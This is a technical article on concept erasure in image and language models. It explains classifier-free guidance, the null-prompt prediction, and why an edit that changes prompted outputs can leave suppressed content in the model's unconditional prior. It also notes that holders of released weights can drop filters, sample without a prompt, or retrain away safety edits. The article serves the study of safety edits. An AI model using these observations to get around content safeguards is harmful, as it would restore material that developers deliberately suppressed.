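# Safety edits to a generative model's conditioning pathway and to its underlying prior

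## How prompts select from what a generative model has learned

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new images, text, sound or video resembling the examples in its training data. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, and the language models behind chatbots. Much of the training data comes from the internet, and some of it is material that developers don't want to reproduce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists copyrighted artistic styles, explicit content and private imagery among the things that image models can replicate. Developers respond with safety edits, which are changes to a trained model that suppress one kind of output and, ideally, leave the rest unchanged. Researchers who work on image models call this concept erasure, and they call the object,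 style, identity or kind of content to be suppressed the target concept.

Many safety edits change what a model generates from a given prompt. Whether they do more depends on what a prompt does.

Luo (2022), in *Understanding Diffusion Models*, puts the aim of a generative model in a line: given samples of some kind of data, learn the distribution $p(x)$ that they came from, so that one can draw new samples at will. Here $x$ stands for one complete output, a whole picture or a whole text. For a broad image model, $p(x)$ spreads over dogs, streets, oil paintings, product photographs and a great deal else, and gives almost no probability to random static. This distribution, before any prompt narrows it, is the model's generative prior. A prompt $c$ picks out a conditional distribution, $p(x \mid c)$, in which the outputs that fit the prompt have most of the probability. The rules of probability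 tie the two together:

$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

In words, the prior is the average of all the conditional distributions, each weighted by how often its prompt occurs.

Suppose the training images carry only two captions: 90 percent have "a photograph of a street" and 10 percent have "a painting in the style of Van Gogh". When prompted with the painting caption, the model produces recognisable Van Gogh brushwork in 80 percent of its images. With the street caption, it does so in 1 percent, because a Van Gogh poster occasionally appears in a shop window. Images with Van Gogh brushwork therefore make up 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 8.9 percent, of the prior.

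If an edit makes the painting prompt return plain landscapes and changes nothing else, the new share is 0.9 percent by the identity. Most of the Van Gogh images are then gone from the prior too, and only the posters remain. This conclusion assumes that the identity still holds after the edit, which is not guaranteed in a diffusion model.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps. It learns to do so by undoing what is called the forward process, which is fixed and needs no learning at all: take a real image and add a little random noise, again and again, until only static is left. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives 1,000 steps as a typical number for images. A formula leads straight to any step $t$ without running through the earlier ones:

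$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and outputs an estimate of $\epsilon$, called the noise prediction. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error of this estimate.

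To generate an image, the sampling software starts with a new field of random static, uses the network to predict the noise in it, and computes a slightly cleaner image from that prediction. It then repeats the prediction and cleaning until no steps are left. The static contains no information about dogs or Van Gogh, though some texts confusingly call its distribution a "prior" too. The model's learned information is in its noise predictions. Aboulalaâ shows that a noise prediction, with its sign reversed and its size rescaled, gives the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. A network that predicts noise well at every step has therefore learned the shape of the whole distribution, although it never computes the probability of any individual image.

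Any noisy image could have come from many different clean ones. Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, prove that the noise prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over these candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. Without a prompt, the candidates come from the entire prior, but once a prompt is added, only images that match it carry much weight. The prompt makes a large difference early in the process, because the picture is then nearly all static and almost anything could lie underneath.

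Text enters through two components. The first is the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The second is cross-attention, a type of layer inside the noise-predicting network that mixes the text vectors into the image at every step:

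$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each text vector supplies a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$), all of them short lists of numbers. The layer compares a location's query with every key, scales the results by the length $d$ of the lists, and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix the values and adds the mixture to the features at that location. A patch of sky can therefore depend heavily on the word "starry" while a patch of ground depends on "village". The keys and values depend on the text alone, so editing the matrices that produce them changes what a word contributes to the picture without changing the rest of the network. The text encoder and cross-attention make up most of an image model's conditioning pathway, the parts and computations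 through which a prompt influences the output.

A model built for prompts still needs some input when there is no prompt. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how developers usually handle this. In a fraction of training examples, they replace the caption with a null condition, and the same network learns to predict noise without text. For a text-to-image model, this null prompt is usually the empty string. The null condition is one more value that the condition can take; in the version for labelled images in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the network accepts any of $K$ class labels or the extra symbol ∅. Drawing images under the null prompt is called unconditional sampling, and it is the closest one can come to drawing from the prior directly. Most image systems compute the null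 prediction at every step anyway, because they need it for classifier-free guidance, a technique for strengthening a prompt's effect that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022).

The prior and the conditional distributions share one set of weights, but the software reaches them through different inputs. In a perfectly trained network, the null prediction would equal the average of the prompted predictions, each weighted by how likely its prompt is given the noisy image so far. Training on consistent data makes this approximately true, but nothing in the network enforces it afterwards. If an editor retrains the response to "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" without checking the null prompt, the model could stop showing Van Gogh for that request but still show 8.9 percent Van Gogh when given the null prompt.

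The empty string passes through the same text encoder and cross-attention layers as any other prompt, so an edit to those parts may shift the null prediction along with the prompted ones. The size of that shift has to be measured for each edit.

### Language models

A language model has no separate channel for the prompt. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands, and it assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

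$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The distribution over whole texts is too large to store as a list, since by Aboulalaâ's count there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. The next-token probabilities at any one position, however, form a list no longer than the vocabulary. To write a text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text so far, has the model compute a new list, and repeats. This procedure gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts.

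Because the first token of a document has nothing before it, many developers put a start symbol at the beginning of every training document, and the model learns which tokens tend to follow it. Sampling from the model with only this symbol as input is the language-model version of unconditional sampling. A prompt is the beginning of a text that the model continues. Some prompts narrow the distribution over the next token much more than others. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, while after "The story begins with", thousands of tokens are plausible.

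Because prompt and continuation belong to the same sequence, the identity that ties the prior to the conditional distributions holds exactly here, both before and after an edit, with $p(c)$ as the model's own probability that a text opens with $c$. An edit that changes only the continuations after some set of openings can therefore raise or lower the probability of any kind of text by at most the combined probability of those openings. If they make up one text in a thousand, the edit moves the prior by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however much it changes the answers that users see. But real training adjusts weights that the model uses in every context, so its effects can spread to openings that nobody targeted.

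In practice, the most important prompts are chats. The software behind a chatbot converts the conversation into a single string of tokens, with special markers for where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. The model then continues the string. Ordinary web pages and books don't contain these markers, so the model learns the format at a later stage of development.

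*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. Pre-training on very large amounts of text takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model continues text as its training data would suggest, so it may follow a question with an answer or, as on a page of exam problems, with more questions. Post-training then refines the model with far less computation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward or penalise outputs according to how well they match people's preferences. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests but declines some of them. When it refuses a request, it does so because post-training has made a refusal very probable after that kind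 of chat opening. This alone does not show whether the model can still produce other continuations, or how post-training affected its continuations of texts that open differently.

### Who controls the sampling

A model's output also depends on whoever runs the sampling software, which sits outside the weights. Aboulalaâ separates a language model's choice of a token into two operations, reshaping the list of probabilities and drawing from it. Chat services nearly always reshape the list. If implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each position, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and a single odd token can derail everything after it. Operators therefore remove the least likely tokens before drawing, so their users read samples from a trimmed version of what the model has learned. Drawing from the full list is the right method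 for studying the learned distribution itself. In an image system, the equivalent choices include the number of steps, how strongly to weight the prompt, and whether to supply a prompt at all.

In a hosted system, the operator makes these choices. The user types into an app or sends requests from another program, and the operator's software formats the request, runs the model and returns the result, often filtering both the input and the output. The operator may let customers adjust a few settings within limits it sets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example of access through an app, and the language model Claude 4 as an example of access through code.

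When a model's weights are released, users have the model file. Released language models include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and most research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a released image model. Users write or download the sampling software, so they can leave out the filters, the chat format or the prompt. They can also train the model further and undo earlier safety training. The developer cannot take the file back, because a hosting site may delete its copy but copies on other people's machines remain. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing such misuse a shared international interest.

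Concept erasure usually aims to change how a model responds to prompts. Kim and Qi formalise this goal as a requirement that a prompt including the target concept must not lead to an image typical of that concept. A model can meet this requirement while its prior stays unchanged. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask whether an erased model has lost its knowledge of the concept or merely avoids generating it.

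An edit that changes only how a model responds to prompts may leave the unwanted content in the model. For a hosted service that always supplies a prompt, avoiding that content may be enough, provided the edit holds up against every prompt users can devise. Once the weights are public, however, users can run the model without a prompt.

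## Classifier-free guidance and the two predictions it combines

Most image systems compute a null, or unprompted, prediction at every step to improve picture quality. Images generated from the prompted noise predictions alone tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly, even with large models. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) say in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the reasons for this are unclear. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. A safety edit can therefore change the image by altering either prediction.

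Classifier-free guidance replaced classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021. Classifier guidance runs a separate image classifier alongside the diffusion model and, at each step, pushes the image in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the requested class. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans raised two objections to this method. First, the classifier has to work on noisy images, so developers must train a new one instead of using an existing one. Second, following a classifier's gradient is also how one makes an adversarial attack, an image altered to fool a classifier, so good scores on classifier-based quality measures might show only that the method fools classifiers.

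### One network, two predictions

Ho and Salimans did without the classifier. They trained a single network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried dropping the label from 10, 20 and 50 percent of the training examples. Dropping 10 or 20 percent of the labels gave about equally good images, while dropping 50 percent gave worse ones, so only a modest part of the training needs to use the null condition. They could also have trained two separate networks, but using one was simpler and needed no extra parameters.

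At each sampling step, the software runs this network twice on the same noisy image. One pass includes the prompt and gives the conditional prediction, $e_c$. The other pass has the null condition instead and gives the unconditional prediction, $e_u$. The software combines them:

$$e = e_u + s\,(e_c - e_u)$$

It then uses $e$ exactly as it would use an ordinary noise prediction. The number $s$ is the guidance scale.

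If $e_u = 0.2$ and $e_c = 0.6$ for a single value in the image, setting $s = 0$ gives 0.2, and the prompt has no influence. Setting $s = 1$ gives 0.6, the conditional prediction. Setting $s = 7.5$ gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2, far outside the interval between the two predictions. The noise added in training follows a standard bell curve, which exceeds 3.2 less than once in a thousand draws, so strong guidance can produce noise estimates that rarely occur in the training targets. Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided images had saturated colours.

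The original paper gives the same rule as $(1+w)\,e_c - w\,e_u$, so $s = 1 + w$. In the example, $s = 7.5$ corresponds to $w = 6.5$, and 7.5 × 0.6 − 6.5 × 0.2 is again 3.2. Later authors use both conventions, sometimes with the same letter, so published scales can be compared only after converting them to the same convention.

Raising the scale increases fidelity but reduces variety. Researchers often measure this with FID and the Inception score. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score rises when a classifier can assign each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. In one set of experiments on small ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans cut FID from 7.27 to 2.43 by raising $s$ from 1 to 1.3. At $s = 5$, the Inception score had climbed from 82 to 421, but FID had risen to 21.53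 because the images, though easy to recognise individually, were too much alike. For DiT-XL/2, a later model that also works from class labels, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* gives an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 at $s = 1.5$.

Now suppose the two predictions agree, at 0.2 each. Their difference is zero, so $e$ is 0.2 whatever the scale. The predictions always agree under the null prompt, because both passes give the network the same input. Raising the scale therefore doesn't change unconditional samples, which look worse than prompted ones. In *No Training, No Problem*, Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) measured an FID of 69.38 for Stable Diffusion without a prompt and 36.63 with prompts but no guidance. They lowered the unprompted FID to 56.65 with a form of guidance that needs no prompt, because it compares the network's predictions for a correct and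 a slightly wrong step number. Anyone looking for a target concept in unconditional samples has to allow for their poor quality, which can make the concept hard to recognise.

The same algebra applies to edited models, and some safety edits use the guidance formula in training. If an edit makes the prediction for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" equal to the null prediction and leaves the null prediction unchanged, the prompt has no effect at any guidance scale, and the model samples from its prior. In the earlier example with two captions, 8.9 percent of those samples would still have Van Gogh brushwork.

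### The implied classifier

The name "classifier-free" is slightly misleading, because a classifier is still there in the mathematics. Let $p_t(x_t)$ be the distribution of noisy images at step $t$, and $p_t(x_t \mid c)$ the distribution of those whose originals came with prompt $c$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(c \mid x_t) = \frac{p_t(x_t \mid c)\; p(c)}{p_t(x_t)}$$

The left side is a classifier. It is the probability that a given noisy image came with the prompt $c$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on the image:

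$$\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$$

Up to sign and size, the gradients on the right are the two noise predictions. By the conversion in Fu and Wang, an exact prediction is the gradient multiplied by $-\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t = \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$ is the amount of noise at step $t$. Therefore

$$e_c - e_u = -\sigma_t\, \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$$

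The difference between the two predictions points away from images that fit the prompt. Since the sampler removes the noise it predicts, each step moves the image towards them. Putting this into the guidance formula gives

$$e = -\sigma_t\, \nabla \log \left[\, p_t(x_t)\; p_t(c \mid x_t)^{s} \,\right]$$

and the expression in brackets is proportional to $p_t(x_t)^{1-s}\, p_t(x_t \mid c)^{s}$. So the scale is an exponent on the implied classifier.

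In the two-caption example, 90 percent of images with Van Gogh brushwork came with the painting caption (0.10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.089), compared with only 2 percent of all other images. These figures are the implied classifier's outputs. Weighting the prior by them with an exponent of $s = 1$ gives the 80 percent Van Gogh share that the painting prompt produces. Weighting it by their squares, with $s = 2$, raises the share to 99.4 percent.

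All this assumes exact predictions. A neural network's outputs are unconstrained, and Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two of them is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Similarly, *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) notes that the ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$ yields a proper probability for the prompt only if the two distributions are consistent under Bayes' rule. An edit that changes the response to one prompt but not the null prediction will usually break that consistency. The sampler can still apply guidance afterwards, but the implied classifier no longer describes which images go with which captions.

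Until recently, it was an open question what guidance improves for general distributions. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, proved that it lowers the average of $1/p(c \mid x)$, the reciprocal of the classifier's probability. This reciprocal is very large for images that barely fit the prompt, so the average depends mostly on them. In the Van Gogh example, the reciprocal is 1.1 for an image with the brushwork and 46 for one without. Unguided samples from the painting prompt average 10, and raising the Van Gogh share from 80 to 99 percent would lower the average to 1.6. The main theorem assumes exact predictions and infinitely small sampling steps, but Jiao and colleagues also show that a real sampler can come close to this ideal.

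### What guided sampling draws from

Guided images are generally not samples from the distribution proportional to $p(x)^{1-s}\, p(x \mid c)^{s}$, because the derivation above works at one noise level at a time. Ordinary diffusion sampling works because the distributions at all noise levels come from the same clean images with different amounts of noise added. This is no longer true with guidance. Adding noise to two distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise, so the guided predictions at successive steps don't belong to one consistent process.

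Bradley and Nakkiran found a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their "images" are single numbers, and the prior and the conditional distribution are both bell curves centred on zero, with variances 2 and 1 respectively. The product distribution has variance $2/(s+1)$. They compared it with the output of two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, and its output has variance $(2 - 2^{2-2s})/(2s-1)$. DDIM adds none, and its output has variance $2^{1-s}$.

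| Guidance scale | Product distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Without guidance (scales 0 and 1), the samples have the variance expected from the product distribution, whichever sampler is used. At scale 7.5, the DDIM samples have about a twentieth of the expected variance, and changing the sampler changes the variance more than tenfold.

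For deterministic samplers like DDIM, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the missing correction for any pair of distributions that meets some smoothness conditions. Rewritten in terms of noise predictions, the distribution of guided images is proportional to

$$p(x)^{1-s}\; p(x \mid c)^{s}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \int g(t)^2\, \frac{\lVert e_c - e_u \rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2}\, dt \right)$$

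Here $g(t)^2$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and the integral runs along the path the sampler took to the image $x$. For scales above 1, an image loses probability if the two predictions disagreed strongly along its path. The factor $s(s-1)$ is zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, which is why the first two rows of the table agree. Jiang and Ma also found that the formula closely matched samples from a toy model whose predictions they could compute exactly.

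Strong guidance can produce images that are improbable under the model's own prior. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, drew guided samples from two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, each with its own prompt. At a guidance scale of 5, the samples bunched much more tightly than the original clouds, and some landed where the data had very little probability. The product distribution stayed closer to the data.

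When an edited model still produces a concept, the share of guided images containing it does not measure the concept's share in the conditional distribution, much less its share in the prior. Estimating the conditional share requires samples at $s = 1$, and estimating the prior share requires samples under the null prompt.

### How separate the two predictions are

The guidance formula combines a conditional and an unconditional prediction. Some theoretical work models each with its own network, as *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does. In such a system, an editor could retrain the conditional network and leave the unconditional one unchanged.

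Most systems use one set of weights for both predictions, and in Stable Diffusion the empty string shares its cross-attention matrices with every other prompt. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix that produces the keys, the key for a text vector $v$ changes by $\Delta W v$. The keys for the empty string stay the same only if $\Delta W v_0 = 0$ for each of its vectors $v_0$. An editor can impose this condition, but it won't hold by accident. If the whole network is retrained, there is even less reason to expect the null prediction to stay the same, unless the training includes the null prompt and keeps its output fixed.

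Small shifts in the null prediction also have large effects on prompts unrelated to the target concept. The guidance formula can be written as $e = s\,e_c + (1-s)\,e_u$, so at $s = 7.5$ the null prediction has a weight of −6.5. If an edit raises $e_u$ by 0.01 and leaves $e_c$ unchanged, the guided prediction falls by 0.065 for every prompt. Editors who want to keep ordinary images intact therefore have a practical reason to leave the null prediction as it is, whatever they think about the prior.

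It is also unclear how well the null prediction represents the prior. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues from the poor quality of unconditional samples that the null prediction is cruder than the conditional one. The usual account instead treats the unconditional distribution as the full, detailed mixture of everything the model has learned, from which a prompt selects one part. The paper represents the unconditional distribution as a single bell curve and the conditional one as several distinct clusters around the same centre. In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by $s$ and crowds the samples around one point, the output that the sampler reaches if it starts from all zeros instead of random noise. Pfrommer and colleagues then found both effects in large pretrained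 image models.

A single bell curve greatly simplifies what a network does under the null prompt. But if the null prediction is even somewhat coarse, unconditional samples will underrepresent fine detail that the same weights readily produce when prompted. Finding little of a concept under the null prompt would then be weak evidence that the weights have lost it.

Sadat and colleagues showed from another direction that the null condition has no special status. Their method, independent condition guidance, computes the unconditional prediction by giving the network a condition unrelated to the image, such as a random class label, random text tokens or a vector of random numbers. The justification is again Bayes' rule. If the software draws a condition $\hat c$ without regard to the noisy image, then the image carries no information about it, and $p_t(\hat c \mid x_t)$ is the same for all images.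 Its gradient is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid \hat c) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$$

This argument has a gap when applied to a trained network. The network learned from images paired with matching captions, so given the label "dog", it predicts noise as if there were a dog under the static, no matter how the label was chosen. The effect is small at the start of sampling, when the image is nearly all static and contains hardly any information about its caption, but it should grow as the picture takes shape. Sadat and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated pairs of images and labels lie outside the training data, and they report no trouble from this in practice.

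The measurements for independent condition guidance are more persuasive than the derivation. With Stable Diffusion, standard guidance gave an FID of 20.13 and independent condition guidance gave 20.05. With DiT-XL/2, the figures were 5.56 and 5.50, and random labels worked about as well as random numbers. Because these measurements compare finished, guided images, they show that an unrelated condition can replace the null prompt in the guidance formula, but not that it gives the same noise predictions or that sampling with it alone would reproduce the prior.

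Sadat and colleagues also trained a DiT model only on labelled examples, without a null condition. With independent condition guidance, it reached an FID about 20 percent lower than a conventionally trained model after the same number of training steps. A network trained without a null condition can therefore still supply a usable substitute for the unconditional prediction. For the same reason, an edit that changes only the response to the null prompt would leave most of what the network has learned about the wider distribution unchanged.

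### Guidance in a single pass

Running the network twice per step roughly doubles the computation needed to make an image. Guidance distillation avoids the second pass by using an ordinary two-pass model as a teacher to train a student network, which outputs the combined prediction $e$ directly from the noisy image and the prompt.

FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image model with released weights, is an example. Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, lists guidance distillation as a feature that makes the model more efficient. Black Forest Labs (2025) described this version as derived from the FLUX.2 base model when it announced the FLUX.2 family in November 2025. Another version, FLUX.2 [flex], runs on the company's service and lets developers set the guidance scale.

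In a fully distilled student, the weights contain the effect of guidance, and the sampling software has no separate $e_u$. Users can still leave the prompt empty, but the result depends on whether the distillation included the null prompt. If it did, the student learned to copy the teacher's null prediction, because the conditional and unconditional predictions are equal for that prompt and the guidance scale has no effect. The student then has approximately the teacher's unconditional distribution. If the distillation left the null prompt out, nothing in that training determined the response to it, and the images could follow a distorted version of the prior or no useful distribution at all. Findings about unconditional sampling from Stable Diffusion, where the null prompt is part of ordinary training, therefore need to be tested again on each distilled model.

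## What it means for a concept to be removed

When researchers report that they have erased a concept from an image model, they may be making any of four claims:

- The concept is rare in images generated from prompts that name it.
- The concept is rare under every prompt.
- The concept is rare in the unconditional distribution, which the model samples from under the null prompt.
- The model cannot produce the concept from any starting point, whatever random static the sampler begins with.

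One of these claims can be true of a model when the others are not. For example, the model may return plain landscapes for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" but still imitate his brushwork when a user types the title of one of his paintings or leaves the prompt blank.

### Definitions in the literature

Formal definitions mostly cover only the prompts that name the concept. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, give a strict version and a relaxed one. Let $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ be the set of prompts for the concept and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ the set of images that show it. The strict version requires, for every prompt $c$ in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$,

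$$\mathrm{supp}\big(p(x \mid c)\big) \cap \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} = \emptyset$$

The support of a distribution is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability, so a single possible Van Gogh breaks the rule, however unlikely it is. The relaxed version tolerates a small probability $\delta$:

$$P_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\big] \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, a prompt for the concept may produce it in one image out of a hundred on average.

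A diffusion model is very unlikely to meet the strict version. It starts from Gaussian noise, which doesn't completely rule out any starting point, and a sampler such as DDPM adds fresh noise during generation. An extremely unlikely sequence of noise could therefore produce almost any image. The relaxed version uses the rate at which the concept appears, which researchers can estimate by generating images.

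Measuring how often an edited model still produces suppressed content requires many images per prompt, because the rate is an average over random starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested edited models on prompts whose single benchmark image was free of the suppressed content. With new starting noise, the same prompts produced the content in up to 55 percent of images, depending on the editing method.

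Neither version limits what happens under other prompts. Zhang and colleagues also require the distribution under each prompt on a preserved list to stay close to the original. If "a photograph of a street" is on that list, the edited model should still show a Van Gogh poster in a shop window about as often as before. Taken strictly, this requirement conflicts with making the concept rarer under every prompt.

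Some papers use stronger words for an equally narrow claim. *EraseFlow* (2025) calls a concept "completely erased" once the images under its own prompt have the same distribution as images under a safe substitute prompt. In *TRACE*, Carter (2025) promises a model that cannot produce the concept, but the formal criterion covers only prompts that contain the concept's name. For these prompts, the edited model must generate what the original would have generated with a neutral word in place of the name. A model edited to remove "car" can meet this criterion and still draw cars for "a traffic jam of cars", because the original model would probably draw cars for "a traffic jam of objects".

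### How the rates fit together

Suppose 0.5 percent of prompts name the target concept, and 80 percent of the resulting images show it. All other prompts produce it in 0.1 percent of images. In a consistent model, the concept's share of the prior is

$$0.005 \times 0.80 + 0.995 \times 0.001 = 0.004995$$

or about 0.5 percent. An edit now cuts the 80 percent to 1 percent and leaves the other prompts alone. This satisfies the relaxed definition with $\delta = 0.01$, and the prompts now imply a share of

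$$0.005 \times 0.01 + 0.995 \times 0.001 = 0.001045$$

or about 0.105 percent. But if the edit leaves the null prediction untouched, unconditional sampling still gives 0.5 percent. No collection of captioned images could have both rates, so the edited model contradicts itself. A language model, whose prior always matches its prompted outputs, cannot get into this state.

The chance that 100 unconditional images include the concept at least once is $1 - (1 - 0.004995)^{100}$, or about 39 percent. If the null prompt had followed the edited prompts down to 0.105 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent. The result is very different for a concept a thousand times rarer, both in the prompts that name it and in its stray appearances elsewhere:

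| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that name it | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Rate under those prompts before the edit | 80% | 80% |
| Rate under those prompts after the edit | 1% | 1% |
| Rate under all other prompts | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Share implied by the edited prompts | 0.105% | 0.000105% |
| Share under the untouched null prompt | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Chance of at least one in 100 unconditional images | 39% | 0.05% |

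The rare concept might be the face of a little-known person. Before the edit, the model draws this face on request four times out of five, but only one in 2,000 batches of 100 unconditional images would contain it. Even a sample of 100,000 unconditional images would have only a 39 percent chance of including it. Saying that the edited model rarely produces such a concept unconditionally is therefore a weak claim, because the same was true before the edit.

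A batch of 100 images that doesn't show the common concept is also weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Even if the model still produced it in 3 percent of images, about one batch in twenty would not show it.

In a consistent model, a low share in the prior does put a ceiling on the rate under any one kind of prompt. No prompt's contribution can exceed the total, so

$$p(\text{concept} \mid c) \le \frac{p(\text{concept})}{p(c)}$$

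Lowering the common concept's share to 0.1 percent guarantees a rate of at most 20 percent under the prompts that name it. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 percent would require lowering the share to 0.005 percent. The rare concept's unedited share equals the frequency of its prompts, so the upper bound on its rate under those prompts is 100 percent.

### Where an edit acts and what it changes

A conditioning-level edit changes outputs under certain prompts but leaves the unconditional distribution nearly unchanged. A prior-level edit also lowers the probability of the target concept in the unconditional distribution. These terms classify edits by their effect, whereas papers often classify them by the weights they change.

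The part of a model that an edit changes is a poor guide to the edit's effect. Lu and colleagues distinguish guidance-based avoidance, in which the edited model steers away from a concept it could still produce, from destruction-based removal, in which the concept itself becomes improbable. They tested two variants of ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which retrains a model so that it stops responding to a concept's name. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u changes the weights of the noise-predicting network more broadly, but both behaved like guidance-based avoidance.

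An edit confined to a few layers can also aim to make a concept less likely under every prompt. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) train only small additions to the attention layers, but the target distribution gives images of the concept less weight whatever the prompt.

For language models, *SoK* (2025) distinguishes between methods that try to remove knowledge and methods that only try to suppress it in the output. Removal methods work on the parameters, while suppression methods can act on the input, the internal values the model computes from it, or the scores for the next token.

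An output filter changes no weights, but in a hosted image service it can make the concept rare under every prompt, including the null prompt, for as long as the operator keeps it running. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that such a filter must recognise the concept, so the system as a whole still contains knowledge of it.

### The retrained model as the ideal

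For researchers, the ideal is usually a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, often called the gold standard or the retain-only model. Its prompted and unprompted predictions come from the same training data, so they should not contradict each other as they do in the example, apart from ordinary training error. Retraining a large model for every deletion is too expensive, but smaller experiments can use a retrained model as a reference.

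Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made their base models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on images in many styles. They trained the reference models without images in the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. When prompted for Van Gogh, the reference models from different training runs consistently produced the same recognisable but wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. A classifier judged 99 percent of these images not to be Van Gogh.

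The edited models did about as well as the reference models on the classifier but behaved quite differently. ESD scored 100 percent and EraseDiff, another retraining method, scored 98 percent, but their images had hardly any style. Cho and colleagues measured the difference with FADE, which draws images from two models under the same prompt and estimates how much less probable each model's images are under the other model. For Van Gogh, two reference models from different training runs were 1.9 apart. The unedited model was 108 from its reference, ESD was 209 and EraseDiff was 328. All four editing methods in the study moved the model further from the reference for all three styles.

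These figures show that the edits don't reproduce the effect of never training on a style, and that an observer could notice the missing style and infer which artist the developer had suppressed. They don't show that the edits failed to suppress the style, since a plain picture also lacks Van Gogh's brushwork. If the reference models too started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, their original training data included Van Gogh's paintings, and they lacked only the collection's version of the style. FADE compares outputs under given prompts, so these figures also don't show whether the unconditional distributions agree.

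Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained on facts about invented authors. When asked for the profession of one author's father, models that had not been trained on the answer gave plausible guesses such as dermatologist or videographer. One edited model repeated an irrelevant word, and another often declined to answer.

Closeness to a retrained model can also be a misleading test of removal. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) trained a language model on two sets of made-up facts, then built a reference model by repeating the training without the set to be forgotten. On the usual measure of distance to that reference, a model could score better because of knowledge it had kept.

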